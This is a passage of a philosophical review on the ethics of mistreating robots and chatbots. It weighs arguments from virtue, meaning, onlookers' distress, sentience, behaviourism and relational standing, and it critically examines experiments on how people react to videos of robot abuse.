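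Sparrow considers a version of this example in which the former partner sexually assaults the robot. He thinks the act would be wrong even if the person the robot depicts never found out. He adds that the person's distress cannot fully explain why the act is wrong, because it is unclear why it would be so upsetting unless it was wrong already.

However, a robot's shape does not determine what an act toward it means. Sparrow wrote his 2023 article after a young woman in Brisbane kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head. He suggests that some hostility to robots in public places may be a sign of a healthy democracy, because governments and companies increasingly use such technology to watch and police people. The woman's kick could have expressed a dislike of surveillance rather than an attitude toward dogs.

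Even a private act can have a meaning. A diary full of racist insults is racist even if the writer burns it before anyone reads it. But the unread diary does not cause the humiliation and fear that are among the main reasons to object to racist insults in public. The remaining objection is that the writer holds a contemptuous attitude, which is a fault of character. So when an owner is cruel to a robot in private, the argument from meaning adds little to the argument from virtue.

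The objection that cruelty to a robot expresses contempt for people has more force against manufacturers than against owners. Sparrow argues that designing a robot for its owner to rape expresses contempt for women much more strongly than using one does, because the design requires a team of engineers, funding and sustained thought. A company that sold humanoids designed to beg for mercy while their owners beat them would be open to a similar objection, even if every customer used them in private.

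### The distress of onlookers

In *Should violence against robots be banned?*, Mamak (2022) proposes banning violence against robots only in public, so owners could still be violent to their robots when alone at home. He compares such violence to nudity, swearing and drinking alcohol, which Polish law restricts in public but allows at home. These restrictions spare witnesses an unpleasant experience and do not imply that the behaviour is wrong in itself. Mamak thinks the law should define robots by their appearance, which makes sense if the aim is to protect witnesses.

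Sparrow agrees that other people's distress is a reason not to kick a robot, but "not a very powerful reason", because almost anything a person does may upset somebody. In *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, Sweeney (2022) compares the distress to what people feel at the cinema. She sees a social robot as a machine onto which people project a fictional character. Onlookers may feel a surge of empathy for the character, but it does not last, because they know that nobody was hurt. Sweeney also points out that millions of people, including children, watch televised boxing, where the injuries are real. She does not think repulsion alone can justify a law.

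Mamak partly answers this by pointing out that people choose to watch a film or a boxing match, but a passer-by does not choose to see a man beating a humanoid in the street. That gives the man a reason to go indoors rather than to stop. If the argument also covered people who would be upset merely to know what he does at home, neighbours could object to any private sexual or religious practice that disgusted them, and few people would accept that.

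### Games, crash tests and the missing victim

If it is wrong to beat a humanoid that feels nothing, it may seem equally wrong to kill characters in a video game, play a murderer on stage or wreck a crash-test dummy. The last two are fairly easy to defend. An actor wants to tell a story, an engineer who wrecks a dummy wants to save lives, and neither has to enjoy the thought of suffering. MacIntyre's idea of a practice helps here, because the same blow can belong to activities with quite different aims. Sparrow thinks that police officers and soldiers may one day train on cheap humanoid targets, and that recyclers will almost certainly take humanoids apart. They could do this without cruelty.

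Games are a harder case because some philosophers argue that a "magic circle" protects play and fiction from moral criticism. Sparrow partly sympathizes, since art would suffer if people had to answer for every thought it provoked, but he points out that we do condemn racist representations. He accepts that his argument also supports criticism of violent games.

That need not count against every player, however. Many mainly want to win, and Sweeney describes children flinging the skateboarder at a wall in a skateboarding game because they find it hilarious. If the owner laughs at his robot's falls in that spirit, his pleasure may be just as innocent. But if he relishes its cries, he is more like a player who keeps tormenting a character after winning the game, and it would be inconsistent to excuse that player but condemn the owner. Kershnar, whom Sparrow cites, would apparently excuse both,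 since he argues that enjoying fantasies of immoral acts need not reflect badly on someone's character.

There is a more basic objection. A cruel person wants somebody to suffer, but the owner believes that there is nobody there. Whether this clears him depends on what he is thinking:

- If he half believes that the robot suffers, he is much like someone who tries to hurt a person and fails, and the charge of cruelty is fair.
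- If he knows that it feels nothing but enjoys imagining its pain, he takes pleasure in the idea of suffering. Sparrow would call this cruel and Kershnar might not. Sparrow seems right that it is a fault, though a lesser one than wanting a real victim.
- If he never thinks about pain and just likes the exercise and the noise, he is using the robot as an expensive punchbag. He may be wasteful, but he is not cruel.

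### Which of the four machines each argument covers

The argument from virtue could apply to all four machines, because it depends on what the abuser enjoys. Someone could pull the legs off the six-legged robot and enjoy imagining an insect in distress, or spend an evening enjoying the humiliation he imagines a chatbot feels. In this argument, human likeness matters only because it makes a victim easier to imagine. This is also the only argument that gives the lone owner much reason to stop.

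The argument from meaning applies best to the humanoid, and to the two-legged robot if people see a human figure in it. The six-legged robot looks more like an insect, so tearing its legs off expresses little about people. A chatbot has no figure, but Sparrow notes that a robot can also represent someone through its behaviour, including what it says. Sexist abuse of a chatbot with a woman's name and voice might therefore express contempt for women.

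The argument from onlookers' distress covers any machine whose treatment upsets people who cannot easily avoid seeing it. That could include the six-legged robot as well as the two-legged one and the humanoid, since even the treatment of the insect-like mine-clearing robot upset the colonel. It does not cover a chatbot whose user types insults alone at home.

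## Can a robot itself be wronged?

A man who beats his humanoid robot may be cruel without wronging the robot. He wrongs it only if he has a direct duty to it, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can owe anything to a machine. Some say the machine would have to feel, others that it would only have to behave like a creature that feels, and others that the duty depends on the machine's place in people's lives. Some critics reject all three answers because they regard robots as tools and think that worrying about what we owe them takes attention away from people.

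### Having something to lose

DeGrazia (2022) argues in *Robots with Moral Status?* that nobody can wrong a robot unless it is sentient. By his definition, something has moral status if its interests give people obligations about how they treat it. A cat has moral status because it has an interest in not being tormented.

Something can have needs without having interests. A car needs oil and a painting needs protection from vandals, but neither has a point of view from which anything that happens to it is good or bad. DeGrazia thinks the same is true of plants. The six-legged robot needs its legs to walk, but if it feels nothing, it doesn't care when somebody tears them off.

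DeGrazia's idea of sentience includes emotions as well as sensations. He imagines a robot that has no bodily feelings but is annoyed at getting a child to school late for the second time in a week. If it really minds, it is sentient. A chatbot could therefore be sentient in principle without having a body, and insulting it might then be cruel. However, a robot that thought consciously but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would have no interests and so no moral status.

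A sentient robot would not need to be much like a person to deserve protection from cruelty. DeGrazia is inclined to reserve rights for persons, by which he means beings that see their own lives as a kind of story. But he thinks there would be a significant presumption against making any sentient robot suffer, as there is with laboratory animals.

The philosopher Frances Kamm objected to DeGrazia's view with the example of angel-like beings who never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant but prefer to act morally. Someone who stopped them from doing so would seem to act against their interests, even though they are not sentient. DeGrazia replied that if the angels care about acting morally, they will feel some frustration when they fail, which makes them sentient. If they are completely indifferent, nothing can hurt them, and he thinks that much of the point of moral status is to protect the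 vulnerable.

This reply is slightly hasty, because someone might value a thing without feeling anything when he fails to get it, and DeGrazia holds the position only tentatively. But the disagreement hardly matters for cruelty. A person who blocked the angels' plans might wrong them but could not torment them. Cruelty in the full sense requires a victim who suffers, and therefore sentience, even if a being can have moral status without it.

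### Finding out whether a robot feels

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to tell whether a robot is sentient. When researchers ask whether a lobster feels pain, they can compare its nervous system with ours and consider how pain might have helped its ancestors survive. DeGrazia points out that neither kind of evidence is available for robots, unless somebody builds them with living nerve tissue.

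A human-like appearance is no evidence that a robot is sentient. A robot's face can twist like a person's because a designer put motors there, and the designer could put the same face on a machine that felt nothing. When a monkey's face twists much as a person's does, the likeness probably comes from shared ancestry, which also gave the monkey a similar brain.

DeGrazia finds two tests developed by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner promising. In one, the Chip Test, surgeons would gradually replace small parts of a patient's brain with microchips, for instance because of a tumour, and pause to ask whether the patient had noticed any loss of conscious function. If the patient had not, the material in the chips could apparently support consciousness, at least inside a human being. A particular robot with such chips still might not be conscious.

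In the AI Consciousness Test, an interviewer would ask a machine about ideas that seem hard to grasp without having experiences. Examples are an afterlife without a body, or two people who use colour words the same way but whose experiences of red and green are swapped. A machine that answered convincingly would probably be conscious, provided it had not learned the answers from people. Schneider therefore proposes restricting the information the machine has beforehand. Ordinary chatbots learn from huge amounts of human writing, including writing about souls and consciousness, so their fluent answers are weak evidence of consciousness. The six-legged robot cannot answer, but neither can a baby or a cat, so its silence does little to show that it lacks experiences.

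Since we cannot be certain whether a robot is sentient, one can argue from probability. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) gives the example of Jeff Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025), which bases the moral status of AI on a capacity for sentience, or even just a high probability of one. In 2022, DeGrazia assumed that existing computers and robots merely processed information. Any estimate for newer systems depends heavily on which theory of consciousness one accepts, and the theories are controversial.

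### Judging robots by their behaviour

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), thinks that people can decide how to treat a robot without first settling what goes on inside it. He begins with an incident in October 2017, when Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a human-like face and voice built by Hanson Robotics. Sarah Porter, the founder of the World AI Summit, joked that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, calling it Isobel and teaching it to walk. The joke assumes that a performance can never be enough for moral status. Danaher argues that it can be, in roughly five steps:

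1. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly. People infer them from what it does.
2. When a dog yelps and pulls away from something that hurts it, people treat this as a sufficient reason to believe that they have duties to the dog.
3. If a robot consistently behaves in the same way, they must either accept similar duties to the robot or stop relying on this behaviour in the case of the dog.
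4. If they stop relying on it, they will have to rely on some other behaviour, which a robot could also display.
5. So a robot that behaves roughly like a being with moral status should have the same moral status.

Danaher calls this theory about evidence ethical behaviourism. He allows that sentience may ultimately give dogs and people their moral status, so he need not disagree with DeGrazia about why cruelty is wrong. They disagree about what evidence is enough to establish that status. DeGrazia's preferred interview also relies on behaviour, but he treats the answers as evidence that could mislead, whereas Danaher thinks consistent behaviour is enough. Danaher would even treat a philosopher's "zombie", which acts exactly like a human being but has no experiences, as a human being, since he thinks nobody could ever confirm that it was a zombie.

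For Danaher, a robot has to match only the behaviour that gives people their reason for recognising duties to the being it is compared with. For the duty to avoid causing pain, the relevant behaviour is how a creature reacts when something hurts it. He thinks it would be odd to deny a robot moral status because it did not sweat or scratch its nose, and he doubts that it would need human-like skin, facial gestures or two legs. He also counts brain activity as behaviour, because scientists can observe and record it.

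People's duties to the robot would depend on their duties to the being it resembles. If it behaved like an animal, they might have a duty not to damage it, erase its memories or switch it off without a very good reason. Some critics think robots need less protection because owners can replace their parts and restore their memories from a backup. Danaher replies that cochlear implants don't make it acceptable to deafen someone. That is right, but if the six-legged robot did have moral status, tearing off a leg that its owner could replace that afternoon would presumably still be less bad than maiming an animal for life.

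### Trained and faked behaviour

The obvious objection is that engineers can train or program a robot to act hurt. Michael Hauskeller, whom Danaher quotes, argues that if a robot's design and programming can explain its behaviour, we have no good reason to believe that the behaviour expresses anything morally significant. Danaher answers that a being's origins do not settle its moral status. Evolution designed human beings, in a sense, and a baby whose parents had altered its genes would matter as much as any other baby.

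Danaher adds that people can detect fakes by looking for inconsistencies. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running down the street, you conclude that he was pretending. If he limps everywhere and complains to everybody, you have no grounds for doubting him. Danaher thinks the same test should apply to robots.

The example of the limping friend shows how to tell whether someone who can feel pain is in pain now, but people dispute whether a robot can feel pain at all. A well-made robot dog could limp everywhere and feel nothing. The reply about babies does not quite answer Hauskeller's point either, because his point is about evidence, not worth. A genetically altered baby would still cry with the same kind of body as other babies. A robot's behaviour may be copied, which makes it weaker evidence of feeling. A robot dog's whimper may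 be a recording of a real dog, and a chatbot that complains about an insult may be repeating what people have written when insulted.

Danaher also imagines someone who discovers that their loving spouse of twenty years is a silicon-based alien. He thinks it would be remarkably cruel to stop treating the spouse as a person, and he is surely right. The example shows that what a being is made of doesn't matter morally. But the example is persuasive partly because nobody designed the alien to seem loving. If the spouse turned out to be a product that a company built to keep a customer paying, it would be reasonable to have some doubt about the love.

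Danaher could accommodate these doubts, because he is willing to include a machine's inner workings in the comparison if people believe they matter. Finding the recording inside the robot dog would then count against it. But he thinks inner workings probably don't make a critical difference. If they were left out of the comparison, a company could give its products a moral claim on everybody else just by making them cry convincingly.

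It is also unclear how much a robot would have to do to qualify for moral concern. Danaher considers a high standard, the behaviour of a competent adult, and a low one, the behaviour of a chicken or a mouse. Several philosophers think it is worse to exclude a being that deserves moral concern than to include one that does not. This favours the low standard, but Danaher notes that robots may be close to meeting it already, and he finds neither standard entirely satisfactory. Requiring more behavioural evidence from a robot than from a mouse need not be prejudice against machines, because a mouse's nervous system and ancestry already suggest that it feels pain.

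### Standing that comes from relationships

DeGrazia and Danaher first ask what a robot is like, and then decide what people owe it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think people do the reverse: they meet a dog, a stranger or a robot in some relationship, respond to it as somebody or as a mere thing, and only then "find" the properties that justify the response. They conclude that a robot's moral standing comes from its relationships and not from anything inside it. This is a bolder claim than Coeckelbergh's argument that people should treat some robots with consideration because of the humans involved with them.

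Gunkel and Coeckelbergh came to this position by different routes. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when another being confronts us and calls for a response. Levinas had human beings in mind, and Gunkel extends the idea to machines. Coeckelbergh stresses that language, technology and existing social relations shape how people see an entity before they consider its moral status. In a joint article about animals, which Danaher summarises, they single out naming an animal and letting it live in the house as two things that can bring it into the moral circle.

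Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Towards a social-relational approach*, argues that it makes no sense to talk about moral consideration for robots in general. A social robot and an industrial robot may deserve different treatment even if they are equally intelligent, because they have different relationships with people. He compares this to how differently people treat pets and pigs. He expects the resulting obligations to be weaker than rights, and he thinks no one can say what they are without looking at the particular relationship.

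One worry about the relational approach is that it makes moral standing a matter of popularity. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, mentions the volleyball in the film *Cast Away* and a child's security blanket. People form attachments to such things, so either these objects have moral standing too or somebody has to decide which attachments count. Sætra also points out that the relationship with a robot is one-sided. A person may feel a rapport with Paro, a robotic seal, but under the relational approach it doesn't matter what, if anything, happens in the seal.

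The worry is more serious for machines that nobody likes. If moral standing comes only from relationships, a sentient grey box that everyone ignored might have none, and somebody could torment it without wronging it.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that moral standing depends on standards that a community sets together and keeps renewing, not on what one individual believes or wants. Once a community has recognised something's moral standing, one person cannot change that social fact by disagreeing. This answers the case of the volleyball, since one castaway is not a community, but not the case of the grey box, because a whole community can be wrong about whom it leaves out.

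They know that communities can do this. One of their main complaints about the rival approach is that powerful groups have used properties such as rationality to exclude other people. But to say that a slave-owning society was wrong to exclude its slaves, one needs a reason from outside that society's own relationships. The natural reason is that the slaves could think and suffer just as their owners could, which is a claim about properties. Danaher similarly suggests that it may have been wrong to overlook how alike the two groups behaved.

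One can also doubt that a relationship could make the robot itself a victim. If a visitor smashes a robot that a family has named and grown fond of, he wrongs the family. DeGrazia would say that he cannot wrong the robot unless it has a point of view from which things can go badly. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would presumably answer that this assumes we must settle what a robot is before deciding how to treat it, which they reject. But they would then need to explain what wrong the visitor did to the robot beyond what he did to the family.

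### When anthropomorphism counts in itself

DeGrazia thinks anthropomorphism can only mislead people about which machines feel. Danaher also treats it as a bias, which a demanding standard of behaviour might help correct. Darling argues that it matters because of how it affects people. On some versions of the relational view, it is even part of what gives a robot moral standing.

Sætra objects that the relational view relies on robots' properties after all, since how people relate to a robot depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to exclude properties, and that they count them as they appear to people within a relationship. This idea goes back to Coeckelbergh's 2010 article. If they are right, and people see fear in the way a humanoid backs away from a blow, that perceived fear is itself a reason to treat the humanoid well, even if it feels nothing.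 Protecting only the robots that people anthropomorphise would then make moral sense, although a robot that people experienced as an animal might have an equally good claim to protection.

Other relational views do not have this consequence. Gunkel has also argued that a robot's standing should depend on its role in society, and a machine can play an important role without seeming human. He is also suspicious of valuing others for their likeness to us. Sætra quotes his complaint that a proposal based on how people see robots "remains thoroughly anthropocentric and instrumentalizes others", then makes the same complaint about Gunkel. In care ethics as it developed for animals, a relationship counts only if it is mutual. By that standard, a robot must really be able to take part in the relationship, even if people already feel that it does. Sætra thinks this would probably exclude even the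 most sophisticated robots.

### Robots as tools

According to Danaher, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson accepts in her 2010 paper *Robots Should Be Slaves* that engineers could build robots with moral status, but argues that they should not. Despite what the title may suggest, she does not argue that we may enslave robots that are persons. She objects that people could no longer use robots with moral status simply as instruments, and might blame them for harm that humans had caused. She also considers the robots' own welfare, and asks why anyone would design a machine to be in the position "of fearing injury, extinction, or humiliation".

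Bryson therefore agrees with DeGrazia more than the title suggests. DeGrazia notes that if engineers took care never to make sentient robots, her "slaves" would just be complicated tools. Danaher doubts that any rule could stop engineers from building robots with moral status, particularly if behaving like a mouse is enough to have it.

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) go further than Bryson, arguing that robots are not the kinds of things that could have rights. They see robots as mediators of human beings, and think the debate about robot rights concentrates on first-world problems at the expense of urgent ethical ones. In a later talk, *Debunking Robot Rights*, van Dijk, Birhane and Pascuale add that machines are elements within human life that shape what people do, not the kind of being that we are.

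The tool view describes today's robots rather well. A warehouse robot is part of how a company organises its workers, and it is more useful to ask how the workers feel than how the robot does. But being a different kind of thing from us cannot by itself rule out moral status, since dogs are different from us too. Nor can being made and owned by people, since people breed and own dogs and, as Danaher points out, once owned other people. Defenders of the tool view need to show that no machine could ever have a point of view of its own, and DeGrazia thinks nobody knows enough about the mind to show this.

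A separate objection is that concern for robots is misplaced because it takes effort away from more important problems. OpenGlobalRights' *The flawed case against more-than-human rights* notes that many commentators raised this objection when a Google engineer sought legal representation for an AI system he believed was sentient. The article rejects the assumption that the supply of intellectual effort is fixed, and argues that people should decide through politics which problems come first. Sætra also rejects the idea that all researchers should work on whatever the critics consider most important, and notes that people have accused defenders of animals and nature of neglecting human beings.

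That is a fair defence of research, but governments have limited time, and a gesture towards robots can insult people even if it takes nothing from them. Bryson criticised Sophia's citizenship because Saudi Arabia did not recognise the full rights of many people, particularly women and migrant workers. This complaint does not show that a robot cannot be wronged. If a machine did suffer, the greater suffering of humans would be a reason to help them first, but it would not justify letting people torment the machine.

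### What each view says about the four machines

According to the tool view, nobody can wrong any of the four machines. On this view, the questions worth asking are about people, such as who has to repair the humanoid or which company profits when a user spends an evening insulting a chatbot.

On DeGrazia's view, the four machines also have the same status for now, because neither a human shape nor talk learned from people is evidence of feeling. If good evidence of sentience appeared, it could come from the chatbot as easily as from the humanoid, and the two-legged robot would have no better claim than the six-legged one.

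Danaher's view can distinguish between them by how they behave, not how they look. The two-legged robot falls when somebody kicks it, but this gives it no claim, since an ordinary object can fall too. To have a claim, it would have to behave as a hurt animal does, for instance by avoiding the person who kicked it. The same goes for the humanoid and for the six-legged robot, which would need neither a face nor a voice to do this. The chatbot cannot flinch, but Danaher suggests that cognitive behaviour may be what matters at the high standard, and a good chatbot now converses much more like a competent adult than Sophia did. It would still have to be consistent, so a chatbot that says it is hurt in one conversation and denies having any feelings in the next has not passed Danaher's test.

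The answers vary most under the relational views. If a robot's claim depends on how its features appear to people, the humanoid probably has the best claim of the three, because people easily see a person in it. The chatbot may have a better one if its user has named it and confides in it every night, though a stranger who insults it once has hardly any relationship with it. If the claim depends on the robot's role, appearance and personal attachment matter little. The six-legged robot would have a weak claim as a laboratory toy and a much stronger one if soldiers relied on it to clear mines, even if they saw nothing human in it.

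## Do people object more when the mistreated robot looks human?

Darling's argument gives more protection to robots that people respond to as living things, and on some versions of the relational view this response is part of what gives a robot its claim to protection. To apply either, we need to know what makes people respond this way, and human appearance is the obvious candidate. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) cites a 2009 experiment by Laurel Riek and colleagues in which people's empathy for robots and willingness to help them depended on how human the robots looked.

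But people can also pity a robot that looks nothing like a person. In 2013 Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed volunteers videos of somebody tormenting or petting a toy robot dinosaur. The toy cried and choked during the abuse and purred during the petting, according to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*. Küster and colleagues report that viewers of the abuse showed more physiological arousal and expressed concern for the robot.

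### Three robots and three videos

For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang and colleagues showed 201 people recruited online one video each, about 35 seconds long, of people abusing the six-legged robot, the two-legged robot or the humanoid. The viewers then rated how human the robot seemed and how angry and guilty they had felt, and explained their reactions in writing. Software also used their webcams to count facial expressions of anger that lasted less than a second.

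| Average for each group | Six-legged robot | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

People who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid reported over a point more anger than those who saw the six-legged robot, a difference too large to put down to chance. The two-legged robot and the humanoid made people about equally angry. Yang and colleagues write that both also made people feel significantly guiltier than the six-legged robot, but their detailed comparisons support this only for the two-legged robot. People who saw the humanoid rated their guilt 0.45 points higher than those who saw the six-legged robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

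People who watched the two-legged robot made about seven times as many angry expressions as those who watched the humanoid. But they averaged only 0.42 each, so at least 58% of them made none, and a few expressive people could account for much of the difference.

Yang and colleagues published a second paper on the experiment, *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, in January 2026. Both papers report 201 participants with the same average age, numbers of men and women, and test result for humanness, so they almost certainly describe the same people. The second paper adds new analyses but does not repeat the experiment, so it cannot confirm the first paper's findings.

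In the second paper, Yang and colleagues also scored participants' moral outlook, rating them as more "progressive" the more weight they gave to care and fairness compared with loyalty, authority and purity. They split the participants into halves on this score and found no sign that the type of robot affected the two halves differently. Both halves were angrier about the two more human robots and more willing to imagine one of these robots as a buddy.

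### From broken property to bad character

The written answers differed more than the ratings did. Many people who saw the six-legged robot lose its legs were simply curious. One wondered how many legs it could lose and still move, and another thought the video showed a test of how the robot coped with damage. Some felt sorry for it but called the feeling irrational. When viewers discussed whether the treatment was wrong, they mostly asked whether the robot could feel and whether anyone was wasting good property.

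People who saw the two-legged robot wrote about bullying. One imagined a small child as the victim, and several wrote about the people kicking the robot and what the kicking showed about them. People who saw the humanoid made similar remarks, but they also compared its treatment to tormenting animals and disagreed more sharply about the law. One wanted criminal penalties, while another asked whether anyone would protect a toaster and added that a toaster shaped like a human being is "still a toaster".

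Yang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning shifts from property damage to the abuser's character as robots become more human. This seems broadly true of the answers, but the shift was not complete. Some people who saw the six-legged robot also worried that such treatment teaches people to depersonalise living beings, and many who saw the humanoid said it was just a machine. The two papers mostly give themes and quotations rather than counts, so it is hard to tell how many people reasoned each way. One exception is the less progressive half of participants, where about 40% of those who had seen one of the more human robots supported some legal protection, while those who had seen the six-legged robot agreed on treating it as property.

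Moral outlook also affected the reasons people gave. After watching the more human robots, less progressive participants tended to say the abuse reflected badly on the people responsible. More progressive participants condemned it more strongly and often added that robots should have legal protection if they ever become sentient.

### Was it the robot or the laughter?

The videos differed in how people treated the robots, as well as in the robots themselves. In the first, a person methodically pulls off the robot's legs. In the other two, according to the second paper, people laugh as they kick and push the robot. Keijsers and colleagues distinguish bullying a robot from vandalising it, and by that distinction only the second and third videos clearly show bullying. It is therefore unsurprising that viewers of those videos wrote about bullies. They may have been angry because the people were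 laughing, and might have been just as angry if the same people had jeered at the six-legged robot while kicking it. To find out, researchers would have to film that and also film somebody quietly dismantling a humanoid.

Each level of human likeness also had only one robot. The six-legged robot differs from the humanoid in size, movement and resemblance to an animal few people are fond of, and any of these could affect how much people care. A fairer test would use several robots at each level.

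The middle and upper levels may not differ in how human the robots seemed. The humanoid's humanness rating was only 0.24 points above the two-legged robot's, a gap that could be due to chance. In effect, the experiment compared one insect-like machine with two machines that walk on two legs.

The first paper also describes the humanoid inconsistently. It introduces the robot as fully humanoid but later calls it four-legged and animal-like. The second paper identifies it as a Unitree G1, which has two legs. Viewers did compare it to an animal. If the most human-looking of the three robots made people think of animal cruelty, greater human likeness did not simply make them treat the victim more like a person.

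### The uncanny valley

These problems matter most for the claim in the first paper's title. The uncanny valley is the roboticist Masahiro Mori's hypothesis that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, but find them unsettling when they look almost human. People feel comfortable again only when a robot is very hard to tell from a real person. If unease reduced sympathy, people might care least about the abuse of an almost-human robot.

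Yang and colleagues think the uncanny valley appeared in how people perceived the robots but not in how much people wanted to protect them. The two-legged robot scored highest for eeriness and for a "spine-tingling" feeling, yet people who watched it were as angry as those who watched the humanoid, and their faces showed more anger. Yang and colleagues suggest that a robot on the border between machine and human may even strengthen moral concern, because people have no ready rule for how to treat it.

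The evidence for an uncanny valley is thin, because a valley needs a low point between two higher ones. The two-legged robot was reliably eerier than the six-legged one but not reliably eerier than the humanoid, and it stood out from both only on the spine-tingling measure. Viewers also did not clearly see the humanoid as more human than the two-legged robot, so there is little reason to place the two-legged robot between the other two. And nobody would mistake the humanoid, a Unitree G1, for a person, so if the hypothesis is right, it should not be past the valley.

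Viewers also rated the robots after watching the abuse, which may have affected how creepy they found them. Whether or not there is a valley, the results show that people can find a robot unsettling and still be angry when somebody kicks it.

Küster and colleagues found in 2020 that a robot can be unsettling without looking human. They showed people videos of Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, the dog-like Spot, or a Roomba vacuum cleaner, and expected Atlas to cause the most discomfort. On a nine-point discomfort scale, Spot scored 4.64, Atlas 4.22 and the Roomba 3.13. Both advanced robots caused reliably more discomfort than the Roomba, which was also the machine people knew best.

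### The same abuse of a person and a robot

A study can remove differences between the acts by filming each act once and changing only the victim. In June 2019 the studio Corridor Digital released a spoof of the Boston Dynamics videos. In the spoof, people torment Atlas until it turns on them. The robot was a computer animation that followed a human actor's movements. Bartneck and Keijsers got the finished film and the original footage of the actor from Corridor Digital, and cut 14 matching clips of abuse from each. The abuse ranged from insults and kicks to shooting the victim with a handgun.

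Each participant saw either the human or the robot as the victim, and rated every clip from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"). The average rating was 2.40 for abusing the human and 2.53 for abusing the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that people considered it as immoral to mistreat the robot as the person.

That conclusion is too strong, because the study analysed only 127 people and could have missed a modest difference. Bartneck and Keijsers excluded 39 others, most of them because they found the clips unrealistic. These people were less inclined to anthropomorphise in general, so they may also have been less likely to object to robot abuse. With everyone included, the averages were 2.41 and 2.61, a difference close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

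The ratings for the human victim are also strangely mild. The average of 2.40 lies between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", although one clip shows somebody shooting at a person. The actor moved stiffly to supply the movements for a robot, so some viewers may have sensed that the scene was staged. The scale may also have hidden a difference, because viewers rated whether the behaviour was allowed, not how serious it was. Someone can think that shoplifting and burglary are both unacceptable but that burglary is worse.

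Another 2020 study, Küster and Swiderska's *Seeing the mind of robots*, did find a difference. Its 253 participants saw a picture of a hand pointing a taser, or holding out a flower, towards the face of a human or robotic avatar. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), threatening the human avatar with the taser scored 2.29 and threatening the robotic one 3.63, which is not far from neutral. So people don't always condemn mistreating a robot as strongly as mistreating a person, though a still picture of a threat is much less vivid than a film of an attack.

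Bartneck and Keijsers found a clearer difference when the victim fought back. In two further clips, the victim pulls a hockey stick out of a tormentor's hands, then hits and kicks the abusers. Participants rated this 3.74 on average when the victim was human but only 2.99 when it was a robot, apparently because the same blows seemed more abusive coming from a robot. Bartneck and Keijsers take this to show that viewers had anthropomorphised the robot when it was being abused, because people who simply condemned all abuse would have rated the two fights alike.

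It seems at least as likely that viewers did not see the robot as a person. If they had, they would presumably have excused it for defending itself, as they did the human. They may have thought that tormenting anything is bad behaviour but still expected a machine to put up with it. Bartneck and Keijsers mention an earlier study in which children watched someone shut the robot Robovie in a closet despite its protests. A small majority of the 15-year-olds objected to hurting Robovie, but fewer than one in ten saw anything wrong with owning and selling it.

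### Looks and behaviour

A humanoid usually looks and behaves more like a person than other robots do, so an experiment that compares it with a mechanical-looking robot may not show whether looks or behavior matters. The study of Spot and Atlas by Küster and colleagues partly separates the two. Each of its 160 participants watched one video. Some saw Spot or Atlas demonstrate its abilities, others saw a person hit or obstruct it, and a comparison group saw the Roomba.

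Participants thought Spot more conscious than Atlas when nobody was harming either robot. Küster and colleagues suggest that this was because Spot opened a door, which people do not expect of something shaped like a dog. Participants rated the two mistreated robots about equally conscious, but thought that the humanoid Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than Spot. They also judged the treatment of Atlas to be more wrong (3.13 against 3.91, where 1 meant definitely wrong), but this difference was only just reliable and became doubtful once the analysis accounted for viewers' gender.

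Küster and colleagues conclude that human-like abilities may do more than looks to suggest a mind, and that looks may do more to attract compassion. The first claim has weaker support because Spot resembles a dog, and people readily believe that dogs have feelings and personalities. They may therefore have attributed a mind to Spot because of its shape, not its ability to open doors. Küster and colleagues acknowledge how strongly people respond to dogs. A better test would be to show people a plain box on wheels that opened doors.

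If people do feel compassion for a robot without thinking it conscious, this fits what Gunkel (one of the researchers) and Coeckelbergh say about how people come to treat something as mattering morally. It does not show that people are right to treat it that way. Someone who pities a humanoid more than an equally conscious robot dog may just be prejudiced in favour of their own shape.

Ladak and colleagues compared many more features. They gave 1,163 people in the United States written descriptions of two artificial beings at a time and asked which it would be more wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. The descriptions varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a being. This is called a conjoint experiment. The table shows nine of the eleven features. For every feature except the body, it compares beings that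 had the feature "to a great extent" with beings that did not have it at all.

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
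| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Has a robot-like body (compared with no body) | 6.6 |

A human-like body clearly mattered, but some of its effect came from having a body at all, since even a robot-like body added 6.6 points. A human-like body added about nine points more than a robot-like one, less than half the effect of expressing emotions. By these figures, other things being equal, people would worry more about a chatbot that expressed emotions than about a humanoid that expressed none.

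Participants also cared surprisingly little whether a machine tried to avoid damage. Danaher thinks behaviour such as flinching and retreating from harm should count when we ask whether we may hurt a robot. Participants gave more weight to whether the machine treated people well. Ladak and colleagues suspect that this is because people see AI as a threat and grant it moral concern only if it seems friendly towards them. If so, people's concern is a poor guide to which machines could be wronged, because an unfriendly machine could suffer as much as a friendly one.

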